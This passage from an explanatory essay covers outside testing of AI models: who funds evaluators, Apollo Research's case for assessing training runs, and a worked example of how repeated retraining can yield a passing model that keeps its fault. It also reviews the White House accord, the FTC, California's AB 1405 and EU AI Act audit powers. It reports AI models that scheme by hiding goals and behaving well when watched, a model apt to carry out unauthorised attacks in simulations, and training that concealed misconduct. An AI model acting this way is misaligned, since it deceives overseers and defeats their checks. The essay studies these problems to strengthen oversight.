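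It is also unclear who will pay for this testing. CNBC describes the evaluators as mostly nonprofits and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who says they need a workable source of income. Governments could fund the work, as Britain's does through the UK AI Security Institute. Mint reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Because the institute doesn't need fees from OpenAI, it can publish such a result without losing income, but it still relies on developers to let it test models before release.

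### Examining the training as well as the model

Most outside evaluators test a model after training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. A skilled schemer would behave well whenever its developers could catch it. If nobody can follow its reasoning either, tests of the finished model will find nothing wrong. Signs of scheming may have been easier to see halfway through training, before the model learned to hide them.

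Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment. Evaluators could test copies of the model saved at different points in training. They could inspect the developer's training examples, tasks and scoring. They could also review the developer's record of what went wrong during training and how it responded.

That record matters because repeated repairs can produce a model that passes a test without removing the fault. Suppose a test misses a certain fault 20% of the time, and each round of extra training removes the fault only one time in ten. After one round, the model passes because the fault has gone with probability 0.1, or because the test missed it with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance that a model which passes still has the fault is:

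0.18 / (0.1 + 0.18) = 64%

A developer that repeats this until the model passes will always have a clean result to publish. An outsider who sees only that result can't tell whether the model passed at once or after nine attempts. The developer's record would show how many attempts it took, just as a list of all 27 private versions would have shown how Meta arrived at its published score. The record would also alert evaluators to cases like those Betley and colleagues found, in which extra training hid misconduct without removing it.

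Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would gain from a rule that required them. It acknowledges that it isn't sure scheming is easier to detect during training, and that there is no established method for detecting it then. Evaluators need access to develop a method, but developers hesitate to grant access to evaluators who don't already have one. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two saved copies whose behaviour differs sharply.

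Developers' main worry about this is secrecy, since details of how they train models are among their most valuable assets. Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that fit into a few sentences. Evaluators can study bulk information on the developer's own computers, with strict limits on how much they can copy. Ideas are harder to protect because evaluators can't forget them. The usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and chip manufacturers already handle secrets of this kind for competing clients. The comparison is reasonable, though auditors also face professional penalties that AI evaluators mostly don't.

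Delay and expense are smaller obstacles to testing than they may seem. Delay is often the biggest drawback of testing before release, but evaluators who work during training need not delay anything. Several developers could also share evaluators, which would spread the cost of expertise that no single developer wants to pay for. Apollo doubts that developers will willingly pay outsiders just because they might spot expensive mistakes, since developers already look for those. Outside evaluators are most useful for finding faults that the developer has little commercial reason to look for.

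### Pledges and laws

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and appoint an independent committee of its board to make sure problems get fixed.

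The accord is voluntary. It contains no penalties or audit standards, and it doesn't say who may carry out the audits. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies later agreed, on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then.

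As it stands, the accord gives the companies another person to look for faults but little new reason to want them found. A company that picks and pays its own auditor is in the same position as a Gujarat plant before the experiment, except that the plant had a regulator reading its reports. The board committee may help, since directors who have read about a fault can't later claim they didn't know. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but what happened with the Gujarat auditors is a good reason to take her question seriously.

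Existing law may do more than the accord to change what developers want to know. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A penalty for misleading customers would discourage false reports, but a company could avoid it by saying less. A government task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Making developers pay for more of the harm their systems cause would give them a stronger reason to test.

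AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. Registered auditors would have more to lose from issuing a false audit report. The register alone would not give developers any new reason to look for faults, and they could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring tests. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious, large-scale risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that skips a test now risks someone else running it. This changes the incentive to find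 faults as well as the duty to report them, provided the Commission uses its power and can hire people able to do the work.

All these arrangements focus on the gravest dangers. The accord covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The EU's evaluation duties also concern large-scale risks. An auditor could meet all these requirements without testing what the medicine assistant does when a patient faints and refuses her tablets. The clinic can still make that test a condition of buying the assistant, choose the testers itself and insist on seeing every result.
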